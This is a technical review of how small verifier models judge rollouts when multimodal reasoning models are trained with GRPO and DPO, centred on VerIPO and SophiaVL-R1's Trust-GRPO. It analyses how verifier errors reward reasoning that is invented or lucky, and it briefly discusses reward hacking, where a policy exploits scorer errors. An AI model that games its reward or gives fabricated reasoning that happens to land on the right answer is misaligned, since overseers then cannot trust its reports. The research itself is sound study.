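# Small verifier models in the training of multimodal reasoning models, and what their errors do

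## What a verifier does when a multimodal model learns to reason

A multimodal reasoning model is a language model that takes in images or video along with text and writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Late in training, developers teach it to reason, and much of the practice material comes from the model itself. The model attempts a question several times, a verifier judges the attempts, and the training procedure makes the attempts rated higher more likely. A verifier can be a short program that compares an answer with an answer key, or another neural network, often no larger than the one it judges. A neural network verifier makes mistakes, and the training procedure uses its mistaken judgements in the same way as its correct ones.

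### From a video to a rollout

*Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant architecture for video models. A visual encoder turns the frames into vectors, a small connecting network maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes a picture or video and a question as input and produces plain text. Developers train it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another, so that a program can separate the two.

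The model's working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) write a response as $y = [z, a]$, where $z$ is the trace and $a$ is the answer, and call one complete sampled response a rollout. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The probability it gives to response $y$ on input $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The policy picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so rollouts for the same question can differ a lot.

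### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a short video shows a waiter taking one of five cups from a café table, and the question is how many cups remain. The reference answer is 4, and the policy produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | Content of the trace | Answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Five cups, one leaves, four remain | 4 | 1 |
| Lucky | Three cups, the waiter brings one, four remain | 4 | 1 |
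| Slip | Five cups, one leaves, four remain | 5 | 0 |
| Miscount | Six cups, one leaves, five remain | 5 | 0 |

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A rule-based checker compares that answer with the answer key and ignores the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning. A rollout whose reasoning is flawless until a slip at the end gets no reward.

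How often a right answer comes with wrong reasoning depends heavily on what counts as wrong reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the responses of Video-R1-7B, a video reasoning model, on the benchmark MMVU. They found wrong reasoning with a right answer in 2.5% of cases and right reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4%. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards alone, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they excluded right answers that contradicted their own reasoning traces, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%.

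Even that correction is lenient, because their judge model only compares the conclusion of the trace with the final answer. The lucky rollout above would pass, since three plus one is four. *VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test. It derives the correct intermediate steps from existing video annotations, such as object positions and the times of actions, and compares the model's steps with them. After outcome-only training, the model answered 52.3% of questions correctly, but both the trace and the answer were right on only 22.2%. The test is probably too strict, because a trace passes only if it has every required step in order and nothing extra, so a sound argument by another route fails. Rewarding the steps during training raised the share with both right only to 22.9%, so a verifier that can detect bad steps does not necessarily train the model to avoid them.

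### How a judgement becomes an update

Most of this work uses either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns from groups of responses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older recipe, in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from a frozen reference copy. They showed that the best policy under that recipe determines the reward: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the input alone. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same input, so the separate reward model can go. What remains is a loss on pairs:

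$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ is the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of these triples. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy before this stage of training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference.

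Each fraction measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. The loss falls when this ratio grows more for the chosen response than for the rejected one. So an update raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks contrary to their labels. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, but when a verifier builds the pairs, it also supplies the labels.

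GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts, a verifier gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the procedure converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For each token $t$ of rollout $i$, it then computes

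$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The objective that GRPO maximises is the average of $u_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and finally over the questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that produced the group. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding changes in that ratio beyond a margin $\varepsilon$, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The last term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the current policy and the reference policy, and $\beta$ here is the weight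 of that penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while Jia and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used groups of eight.

In the café example the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an outcome reward, every token of a rollout carries the same advantage. The update therefore makes the invented three cups more likely and the correct subtraction in the slip rollout less likely. Huang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in multiple-choice training, where the reinforced shortcut may be as crude as habitually picking a certain option letter. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no learning signal, even if the traces differed in quality.

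### Filtering, scoring and correcting

A verifier that evaluates the trace can be used at several points in this process. It can act as a filter to select which rollouts become training examples. For instance, *VerIPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places a small language model between a GRPO stage and a DPO stage to help sort rollouts into chosen and rejected.

A verifier used as a scorer adds a number to the reward. *SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a 3-billion-parameter model to give each reasoning trace a score between 0 and 1, and combines this thinking reward with the outcome reward to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The scorer rates the trace as a whole, unlike a process reward model, which rates every step.

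A verifier can also correct the policy, which adds the verifier's own words to the rollout. In *Guided Verifier* (2026), a frozen verifier can intervene at each step while the policy is writing, and a small reward term favours rollouts that needed fewer interventions.

A verifier's job determines where its errors end up. If it filters data incorrectly, a bad example stays in the dataset, where a developer could still find it before training starts. If it scores a response incorrectly, the error directly affects the advantage. If it makes a faulty correction, the policy continues reasoning from a false sentence that it did not write.

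### What the verifier has to go on

Some verifiers have a reference answer and only need to check whether the model's answer matches it. A checker that compares strings will treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different, so some developers use a language model to compare answers instead. Other verifiers have no reference. Fan and colleagues' scorer takes a question and a trace and judges the reasoning itself, and *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) trains visual reasoners on the judgements of multimodal verifiers, without labelled answers. Ma and colleagues have reference steps as well as reference answers, but only for the kinds of question that existing annotations can answer.

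Many verifiers for multimodal models never receive the image. Jia and colleagues compared a text-only judge, gpt-oss-20b, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that does receive it. They told the text-only judge that it had no access to the image and should not count a claim as an error if the image could plausibly support it. Such a judge has to accept the three invented cups. Yet the policy trained with it reached 53.8% accuracy, against 49.1% with the visual model. This is weak evidence that access to the image is unimportant, because the text-only judge was nearly three times as large and wrote a short assessment before it gave a score, while the visual model emitted a single token per step.

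### Why developers choose small verifiers

A verifier inside the training loop grades every rollout. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a short run of 100 steps, each with 120 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, which produces about 96,000 rollouts to grade. A self-hosted Gemma model took about half a second per rollout on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for a total of about 14 chip-hours.

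Larger verifiers can take up most of the training time. In *VerIF* (2025), a text-only study of instruction following, a 32-billion-parameter verifier needed about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter replacement took 120 seconds on a single chip, a larger saving in computation than the time alone suggests. A 72-billion-parameter judge in *JURY-RL* (2026) added about 80 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, even though it judged only one answer for each of 128 questions. Verifiers also take up memory. GRPO became attractive partly because it removes the value model used in earlier methods, a network about as large as the policy, and a verifier of that size would cancel the memory saving.

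The hope that a small verifier would be enough dates from the first trained verifiers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. They used this verifier only at test time, to rank 100 new solutions and return the top one, and not to train the solver. A large solver with a small verifier clearly beat the reverse. However, the team suspected that the verifier relied on coarse heuristics, and performance fell when it ranked more than 400 solutions, which they attributed to wrong solutions that it scored highly. In *TinyGSM* (2023), which used much smaller models, growing the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters helped more (7.2%) than growing the solver by the same amount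 (5.1%). Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) moved from judging whole solutions to judging single steps. *DeepSeekMath* put a learned reward model inside the GRPO loop in 2024, and a year later DeepSeek-R1 made plain rule checkers popular. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes older verifiers, which output a score, from generative verifiers, which write a critique. By 2025 multimodal researchers were adding learned judges to their rule checkers, because the rule checkers did not assess the reasoning trace.

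### False positives and false negatives

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the verifier gives. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. Their rates are

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

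The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, not the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and the two differ widely when the policy is weak. If 100 of 1,000 responses are right, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and no false negatives accepts those 100 and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so nearly half of the responses it accepts are wrong.

Both definitions depend on the choice of $r^*$. The rule checker rewarded the lucky café rollout correctly if the designer wants right answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same reward is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues had already used the term that way in 2021.

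A verifier that outputs scores has false positives only once someone sets a threshold. Under GRPO, its effect on training depends on how it ranks and spaces the rollouts within a group. Overrating every trace by 0.2 does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. But if the verifier scores a rollout that invents cups and reaches the right answer by luck above one that reasons soundly, it pushes the policy towards inventing cups.

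## VerIPO: a small language model sorts and rebuilds traces between two training stages

VerIPO is a method for training video models to write longer and more coherent reasoning. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, released it as a preprint in May 2025. It alternates GRPO with DPO and runs the policy's rollouts through four checks between the two stages. One check uses Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model about as large as the policy. The checks determine which responses DPO trains the policy to prefer, and the pipeline rewrites some of those responses before training on them.

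Two problems with GRPO prompted VerIPO's design. When Li and colleagues trained on video questions alone, responses became shorter. GRPO also made traces more likely to support one answer while the answer tag contained another.

### The order of training

The policy starts as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Li and colleagues skip the initial fine-tuning on long worked examples that many teams would do, because such examples for video are expensive to write by hand and noisy when a program generates them. They begin instead with a stage they call reasoning activation, which applies GRPO to about 70,000 text and image problems, most of them mathematics and image reasoning. A further GRPO stage uses about 23,000 image questions and 24,000 video questions.

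In these stages, a response earns a reward of 0.5 for using the required tags and up to 1 more for accuracy. A rule checker scores the accuracy of mathematics and multiple-choice answers as 1 or 0, while near misses on distance questions earn partial credit. The policy samples eight rollouts per question. Li and colleagues remove the Kullback–Leibler penalty so that the policy can explore more freely, and drop groups in which every advantage is zero.

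The verifier then goes through GRPO's rollouts and builds preference pairs from those on video questions. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, starting from the GRPO-trained model. The resulting model goes through another round of GRPO, for which Li and colleagues discarded 80% of the questions that the policy had answered correctly in every rollout. They ran this loop three times. The verifier handles only finished rollouts, unlike the one in *Guided Verifier*.

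### Four checks, one of them by a language model

The accuracy check compares the stated answer with the reference answer, using the same rules as the GRPO reward. For distance questions, an estimate counts as correct if it scores above 0.6 on the partial-credit scale.

The consistency check is where Qwen3-8B comes in. It receives the question $q$ and the trace $z_i$, and it extracts the answer that the trace arrives at. Call this extracted answer $\hat a_i$. A rule then tests whether

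$$\hat a_i = a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in the tag. That is all Qwen3-8B does. It gives no score and no opinion on whether a step follows from the one before. The preprint describes the verifier as a judge of "reasoning logic" and says that this check removes samples with erroneous reasoning, which is a generous description of a reading-comprehension task. A trace full of mistakes passes as long as its last line matches the tag.

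The repetition check is a rule that looks for repeated sentences in the trace. It exists because the models sometimes repeated themselves until they exceeded the length limit. The length check ranks the remaining traces and gives priority to the longest.

So three of the four checks are ordinary programs. Errors specific to a small language model can enter only through $\hat a_i$, but that value is then used in several ways.

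### Four kinds of preference pair

Before building pairs, the pipeline sorts questions by the policy's average accuracy across the eight rollouts. If all eight are right, the question is too easy and usually supplies no pairs. If all eight are wrong, there is no good rollout to prefer, so Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger commercial model from Google, writes the reasoning instead. The preprint does not say whether Gemini's traces have to pass the four checks, or whether Gemini is given the video. The remaining questions have at least one right and one wrong rollout, and the pipeline can use four recipes to build pairs from them.

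**Single-turn pairs** are the simplest. The chosen response is the longest rollout that passed every check, and the rejected response is a wrong rollout picked at random.

**Repetition pairs** contrast the longest correct, non-repetitive rollout with one that the repetition check flagged. The pipeline cuts the flagged rollout to 1,024 tokens to keep training stable.

**Reflective pairs** apply to hard questions, where at most a quarter of the rollouts are right. The pipeline joins two or more different wrong rollouts to make the rejected response. For the chosen response, it joins wrong attempts to a correct rollout with a linking phrase such as "let me check that again". The policy never wrote this text as a whole. It imitates someone noticing a mistake, but the correction need not follow from anything in the failed attempt.

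**Inference consistency pairs** are built from rollouts in which the trace and the tag disagree. If the trace was wrong and the tag right, the whole rollout becomes the rejected response, and a randomly selected consistent rollout with the right answer becomes the chosen one. If the trace was right and the tag wrong, the pipeline keeps the trace and replaces the stated answer with $\hat a_i$. The repaired rollout becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Li and colleagues do not explain how they tell a right trace from a wrong one here. Presumably they test whether $\hat a_i$ matches the reference answer, since none of the checks examines the steps.

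The repaired pairs have an unusual property. Both responses contain the same trace $z$, and the probability of a response is the probability of its trace times the probability of its answer given that trace. In the DPO loss the trace therefore cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,\hat a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,\hat a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat a\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat a\mid x,z)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,z)}$$

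The rest of the update teaches the model to copy its conclusion into the tag but does not directly train the reasoning. The effect is similar in a reflective pair if both responses open with the same failed attempt. If they open with different failed attempts, the update also raises the probability of the one in the chosen response. The preprint does not specify whether the pipeline pairs responses with the same failed attempt or different ones.

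### One question through the loop

Take the café video again, where the right answer is four cups. This time the policy produces eight rollouts.

| Rollout | Trace | Conclusion of the trace | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Five cups, one leaves (longest correct trace) | 4 | 4 |
| Lucky | Three cups, the waiter brings one | 4 | 4 |
| Slip | Five cups, one leaves | 4 | 5 |
| Miscount | Six cups, one leaves | 5 | 5 |
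| Loop | Six cups, then the same sentence over and over | 5 | 5 |
| Three others | Various miscounts | 2, 3 and 6 | 2, 3 and 6 |

All eight traces use the tags correctly, so their rewards differ only in accuracy. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives Sound and Lucky an advantage of +1.73 each and each of the other six −0.58.

Next, suppose that the verifier, Qwen3-8B, reads every trace correctly. Sound and Lucky pass the accuracy, consistency and repetition checks, and Sound ranks higher on length. Sound is the chosen response in both the single-turn pair, against, say, Miscount, and the repetition pair, against a shortened Loop. Two of the eight answers are right, which is exactly a quarter, so the question also qualifies for a reflective pair. Its chosen response starts with Miscount, announces a recount and finishes with Sound, while its rejected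 response joins two miscounts. A fourth pair repairs Slip by preferring the trace with a 4 in the tag to the same trace with a 5. The preference is sensible in all four pairs, and the repair recovers good reasoning that GRPO had just penalised.

### The same question with a misread trace

Now suppose that Qwen3-8B misreads Sound. The trace opens with "there are five cups", and the model extracts 5 instead of 4. Because 5 does not equal the stated 4, the rule marks the rollout as inconsistent. The pipeline then treats Sound as a right answer with wrong reasoning and makes it the rejected response. The preferred response must be a rollout marked consistent with the right answer, and Lucky is the only one left. This reverses the preference between the two traces' reasoning, so DPO will push the policy towards inventing cups and away from counting them. The same misreading also puts Lucky in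 Sound's place in the single-turn, repetition and reflective pairs.

Misreading Miscount does a different kind of damage. Suppose the trace mentions in passing that only four cups are visible at first, and Qwen3-8B extracts that 4 as the answer. Because the reference answer is 4, the pipeline treats the reasoning as correct and only the tag as wrong. It "repairs" the rollout by putting 4 in the tag, after an argument that five cups remain. The resulting pair trains the policy to contradict its own reasoning, which is the habit these pairs are meant to break. The accuracy check doesn't catch the error because the new answer is correct.

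Other misreadings are harmless or merely wasteful. If Qwen3-8B reads Slip as concluding 3, the extracted answer does not match the reference, so no repair takes place and Slip remains an ordinary wrong rollout. Whatever Qwen3-8B extracts from Miscount, the original rollout cannot serve as the correct response in a single-turn pair, because its stated answer is wrong. As long as the reference answers are right, the accuracy check prevents any unmodified rollout with a wrong final answer from being used as a correct response, but it does not check the reasoning that leads to a right answer.

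This makes VerIPO's verifier safer than one that works without reference answers. The main errors left to worry about are false negatives that discard or penalise sound traces, and false positives that accept flawed reasoning. Li and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the extraction or the number of pairs of each type, so how often either error occurred during training is unknown.

### Better agreement at about the same accuracy

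Li and colleagues tested the policy on six benchmarks. VSI-Bench covers spatial layout, and TOMATO covers motion and order in time. Video-MMMU and MMVU require specialist knowledge, and LVBench and Video-MME use long videos. After three iterations, the policy scored higher on four of the six than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when answering without a trace. The policy scored slightly lower on MMVU (66.7% against 67.2%) and LVBench (41.7% against 42.8%). It also beat Video-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, on all four benchmarks for which the preprint gives both scores.

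Li and colleagues also report a stricter measure, Acc-True, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the reasoning agrees with it. On TOMATO, Acc-True rose from 26.5% after the first video GRPO stage to 31.3% after the third DPO stage, and on Video-MMMU it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

The preprint reports plain accuracy separately, and the stage names suggest that both sets of figures describe the same models. Side by side they look like this:

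| Benchmark | Plain accuracy (%) | Accuracy with agreement (%) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 41.9 → 41.3 | 38.4 → 40.1 | 132 → 200 |
| Video-MMMU | 56.9 → 56.8 | 51.2 → 55.4 | 308 → 430 |
| MMVU | 66.6 → 66.7 | 60.7 → 65.9 | 154 → 291 |
| TOMATO | 31.4 → 32.2 | 26.5 → 31.3 | 89 → 202 |

Plain accuracy hardly changes. On Video-MMMU, the policy answers about as many questions correctly at the end as it did before the verifier was involved, and the whole gain on the stricter measure comes from traces that now agree with the answers. On TOMATO, such traces account for about four of the 4.8 points gained on that measure.

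Comparing single stages also shows little change in accuracy from DPO. Averaged over all six benchmarks, plain accuracy was 50.8% after the first video GRPO stage and 50.7% after the DPO stage that followed. In the second iteration of the main run, DPO raised the average by 0.3 points. Li and colleagues also tried two other starting points. Without reasoning activation, the average was 47.9% both before and after DPO. With supervised fine-tuning on the worked examples used for Video-R1, DPO lowered the average by about a point. The preprint reports no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be noise. Reasoning activation, which used rule checkers and no video, had a much bigger effect, raising the average from 42.5% for the untrained model with a prompt to think first to 49.2%.

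The DPO stage still has some use. Someone who reads a trace to decide whether to trust an answer is better off if the trace and the answer agree, and GRPO alone did not achieve that. When Li and colleagues ran a second GRPO round without DPO, agreeing accuracy on TOMATO fell to 25.7%, compared with 28.9% after DPO on the same mix of image and video data. But the claim that VerIPO improves reasoning rests mostly on agreement and length, and length is weak evidence. The pipeline always prefers the longest acceptable rollout, so DPO will make responses longer whether or not the extra text helps.

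Li and colleagues describe DPO as seven times faster than GRPO. One GRPO round took 1,891 minutes for 24,653 samples on eight A800 chips (a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market), and one DPO round took 242 minutes for 20,096 samples. That is 4.6 seconds per sample for GRPO and 0.7 for DPO, a ratio between six and seven. But a GRPO sample is a question for which the policy must generate eight rollouts, while a DPO sample is a finished pair, assembled from rollouts that an earlier GRPO round generated. The timing table also has no entry for Qwen3-8B reading the traces or for Gemini writing new ones. The DPO round itself adds little training time to GRPO, but these figures do not show that DPO could replace GRPO.

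### The verifier never sees the video

Qwen3-8B works from text, so it cannot tell how many cups stood on the table. In the example, Sound was chosen over Lucky only because it was longer. If Lucky had been longer, it would have become the chosen response without any misreading. The rejected response is picked at random from the wrong rollouts, so it could have been Slip. In that pair, a trace with three imaginary cups would be preferred to one with a correct count and a slip at the end, even though every check had worked as designed.

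The reference answer gives some indirect protection against perception errors, since a model that misperceives a scene will usually get the wrong number. This protection is much weaker for multiple-choice questions. If the policy can't interpret the video and guesses among four options, there is a $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%, chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right. Unless that rollout says the answer is a guess, it will contain made-up reasoning that ends in the right letter. It then passes the accuracy and consistency checks and can supply the chosen response. Hard questions, where the policy guesses most, are also the ones that qualify for reflective pairs.

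Other teams' checks use the scene itself or, like that of Ma and colleagues, annotations of it. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which trains models for spatial questions about images, requires both that the trace agree with the answer and that it be grounded in the image. A language model judges agreement. For grounding, a vision-language model scores each sentence against the image, and a rule compares the locations that the trace refers to. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this cut inconsistency from 26.1% to 1.7% and raised the grounding score by 13 points and accuracy by 2 points across seven benchmarks. VerIPO has a similar check for agreement but none for grounding, so its low inconsistency rates do not show whether the final policy describes videos more accurately than the initial one.

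### Agreement is not correctness

A policy can become more consistent by reasoning its way to the right answer more often, or by stating the wrong answer that its reasoning implies. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) often saw the second in *CORA*, which adds a consistency reward to GRPO for image models. They sorted responses by whether the answer was correct and whether the trace supported it. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, consistent and correct responses rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while consistent but wrong responses rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Among consistent responses, the share with the right answer stayed at a little over a fifth.

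The outcome was much better on a set of visual puzzles, where consistent and correct responses rose by 11 points and consistent but wrong ones by less than 2. So the value of agreement depends on whether the policy can solve the task. VerIPO guards against consistent errors better than a consistency reward alone would, because its chosen responses must also match the reference answer. Even so, its results fit the same pattern, since the policy became much more consistent while its plain accuracy stayed about the same.

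Findings differ on whether the trace or the stated answer is more often right when the two conflict. In *CORA*, Cao and colleagues found that the stated answer was right more often than the answer the trace implied, which they attribute to outcome rewards that train the answer tag but not the trace. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in a video model, where correct reasoning with a wrong answer was by far the more common mismatch. In VerIPO, if Huang and colleagues' pattern holds, most mismatches can be repaired by changing only the answer tag. If the pattern in *CORA* holds instead, most of the useful mismatches lead to pairs that reject the whole rollout, and the quality of those pairs depends on the randomly chosen replacement.

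Comparing end points also misses several ways reasoning can fail to support an answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a framework for auditing the traces of language models, checks only internal coherence, as VerIPO does, but divides inconsistency into six subtypes. VerIPO's rule detects the subtype called reasoning reversal, in which the trace reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another. Other subtypes include traces that argue for incompatible conclusions, traces that raise considerations the answer ignores, and traces too thin to have produced so specific an answer. A response could have any of these faults and still end on the same number as its tag. VerIPO's preference for long traces discourages thin ones, but it does not address internal contradictions and may allow more of them.

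### No experiment changes the verifier

The preprint's ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, take out types of preference pair. Their effect on the inconsistency rate is clear, and a little strange:

| Model | MMVU (%) | TOMATO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the second GRPO round | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| After DPO with all pairs | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| After DPO without consistency pairs | 6.7 | 7.6 |
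| After DPO without reflective pairs | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Removing the reflective pairs hurts consistency almost as much as removing the pairs designed for it. One possible reason is that every recipe draws its correct rollouts from the set that passed the checks, so each pair type carries some of the consistency signal. Because of this overlap, the run without consistency pairs still depends on Qwen3-8B. Measuring Qwen3-8B's contribution would require building pairs from the accuracy, repetition and length checks alone, or retraining with a better or worse extractor. Li and colleagues did neither. They also did not remove the traces written by Gemini, so an unknown part of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model.

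Cao and colleagues compared two verifiers in a different setting, as the source of a consistency reward in GRPO. They replaced their usual verifier, a small text encoder trained for the purpose, with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini gave fewer inconsistent responses (5.9% against 7.4%) but was less accurate on a spatial benchmark (75.3% against 78.2%), so the inconsistency rate alone would have favoured the less accurate policy. Plain GRPO with no consistency reward reached 77.8%. This is a single comparison on a single task, and a reward inside GRPO differs from a filter before DPO, but the 2.9-point gap is larger than any change in average accuracy that VerIPO's DPO stages produced.

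The inconsistency rates are also open to doubt. Between the first GRPO stage and the last DPO stage, they fall from 17.4% to 2.5% on TOMATO and from 15.7% to 5.0% on Video-MMMU, but the appendix that lists them does not name the model that measured them. If it was Qwen3-8B, the policy was trained against the same model that later graded it, and part of the fall could come from conclusions that Qwen3-8B finds easier to extract. The low final rate would then show that Qwen3-8B rarely reports a false mismatch on the finished policy's traces, but not how many real mismatches it overlooks. The same applies to Acc-True, which also requires a judgement of agreement. Cao and colleagues stated that GPT-5 measured their results and a text encoder supplied the reward, but the two were not fully independent because they had trained the encoder on GPT-5's labels.

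### The follow-up

No revised version of the preprint seems to have appeared, but the same group used the method again in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), which describes a model for text, images, video and audio. The group replaced GRPO with GSPO, a related method that computes the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token. A language model judge selects rollouts with logical reasoning and accurate answers as positive examples, and Gemini-2.5-Flash again supplies demonstrations where the policy scored zero. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* cites VerIPO for the details and does not name the judge, so it is unclear whether the judge still only extracts a conclusion or now also assesses the argument.

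This time, plain accuracy improved after DPO. The average over four image benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 41.9%, with most of the gain on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 63.9%. On MMMU, which tests university-level knowledge, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 45.8%. The group added the DPO stage because the accuracy reward had almost stopped improving during GSPO. Demonstrations from a stronger model are an obvious way to get past such a plateau, and the results do not separate their effect from that of the judge's selections.

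## Small verifiers that score the reasoning during policy optimisation

VerIPO's language model judges rollouts between training stages. In SophiaVL-R1, Fan and colleagues instead use a small model inside the GRPO loop, where every score becomes part of a rollout's reward. They expected some scores to be wrong and worried about reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of solving the task. To limit the effect of these errors, they designed a variant of GRPO called Trust-GRPO.

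### A small copy of a large judge

To make the scorer, Fan and colleagues first ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and collected 470,331 of its responses, so that the training examples would contain the mistakes this policy makes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model ten times larger, then gave each response a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its prompt lists five criteria:

- whether each step follows from the previous one
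- whether the methods and facts are right
- whether the trace contains flaws or unsupported assumptions
- whether it keeps to one language
- whether it avoids repetition

The prompt tells the judge to concentrate on the reasoning, not on whether the final answer is correct, and to output only the number, so it cannot work through the problem first. Since two of the five criteria concern presentation, a sound but wordy trace and a tidy one with a false premise could both score 0.7.

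Fan and colleagues removed noisy examples with hand-written rules and sampled the rest to spread them across the range of scores. That left 156,703 examples, with 5,000 to 15,000 in each of ten score bands. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these for two epochs to reproduce the 72-billion-parameter model's scores, so the small model also learns the large one's mistakes.

The large judge received the image. The paper mentions only the question and the trace as inputs to the small one, but the script in its model card, Hugging Face's *SophiaVL R1 Thinking Reward Model 3B*, attaches the image whenever the question has one. The small scorer could therefore detect that the café table held five cups, not three, whereas Qwen3-8B in VerIPO could not.

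Two published examples show how the scorer rates correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. In a geometry problem, one trace mixes up a side length and an angle, reaches 22.33, which is not among the options, and then gives 6, which happens to be correct. The scorer gave that trace 0.2 and a sound one 0.9. On a second problem, it gave a flawed trace 0.7, only 0.2 below the sound one.

### How Trust-GRPO weights the score

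For each rollout $i$, a rule checker gives an outcome reward $R_i^o$ and the small model gives a thinking reward $R_i^t$. Trust-GRPO splits the group into right answers ($R_i^o \ge 0.5$) and wrong ones, and averages the thinking rewards in each part. Call the averages $\mu_c$ for the right answers and $\mu_w$ for the wrong ones. The trust weight is

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_c \ge \mu_w \\ e^{\mu_c-\mu_w} & \text{if } \mu_c < \mu_w \end{cases}$$

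and the total reward is

$$R_i = R_i^o + \gamma\,\alpha\,e^{-s/T} R_i^t,$$

where $s$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps (1,500) and $\alpha = 0.3$. The idea behind $\gamma$ is that good reasoning should usually lead to right answers, so a scorer that prefers the wrong ones deserves less trust on that question. The weight costs nothing extra to compute, because GRPO already has the whole group. The factor $e^{-s/T}$ is an annealing term, which makes the thinking reward count for less as training goes on.

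Trust-GRPO can reduce the effect of a bad score but never discards it, because neither factor can get close to zero. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them is at most 1 and $\gamma$ is at least $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The annealing factor falls from 1 to 0.37. When both factors are at their minimum, the thinking reward still has 14% of its original weight.

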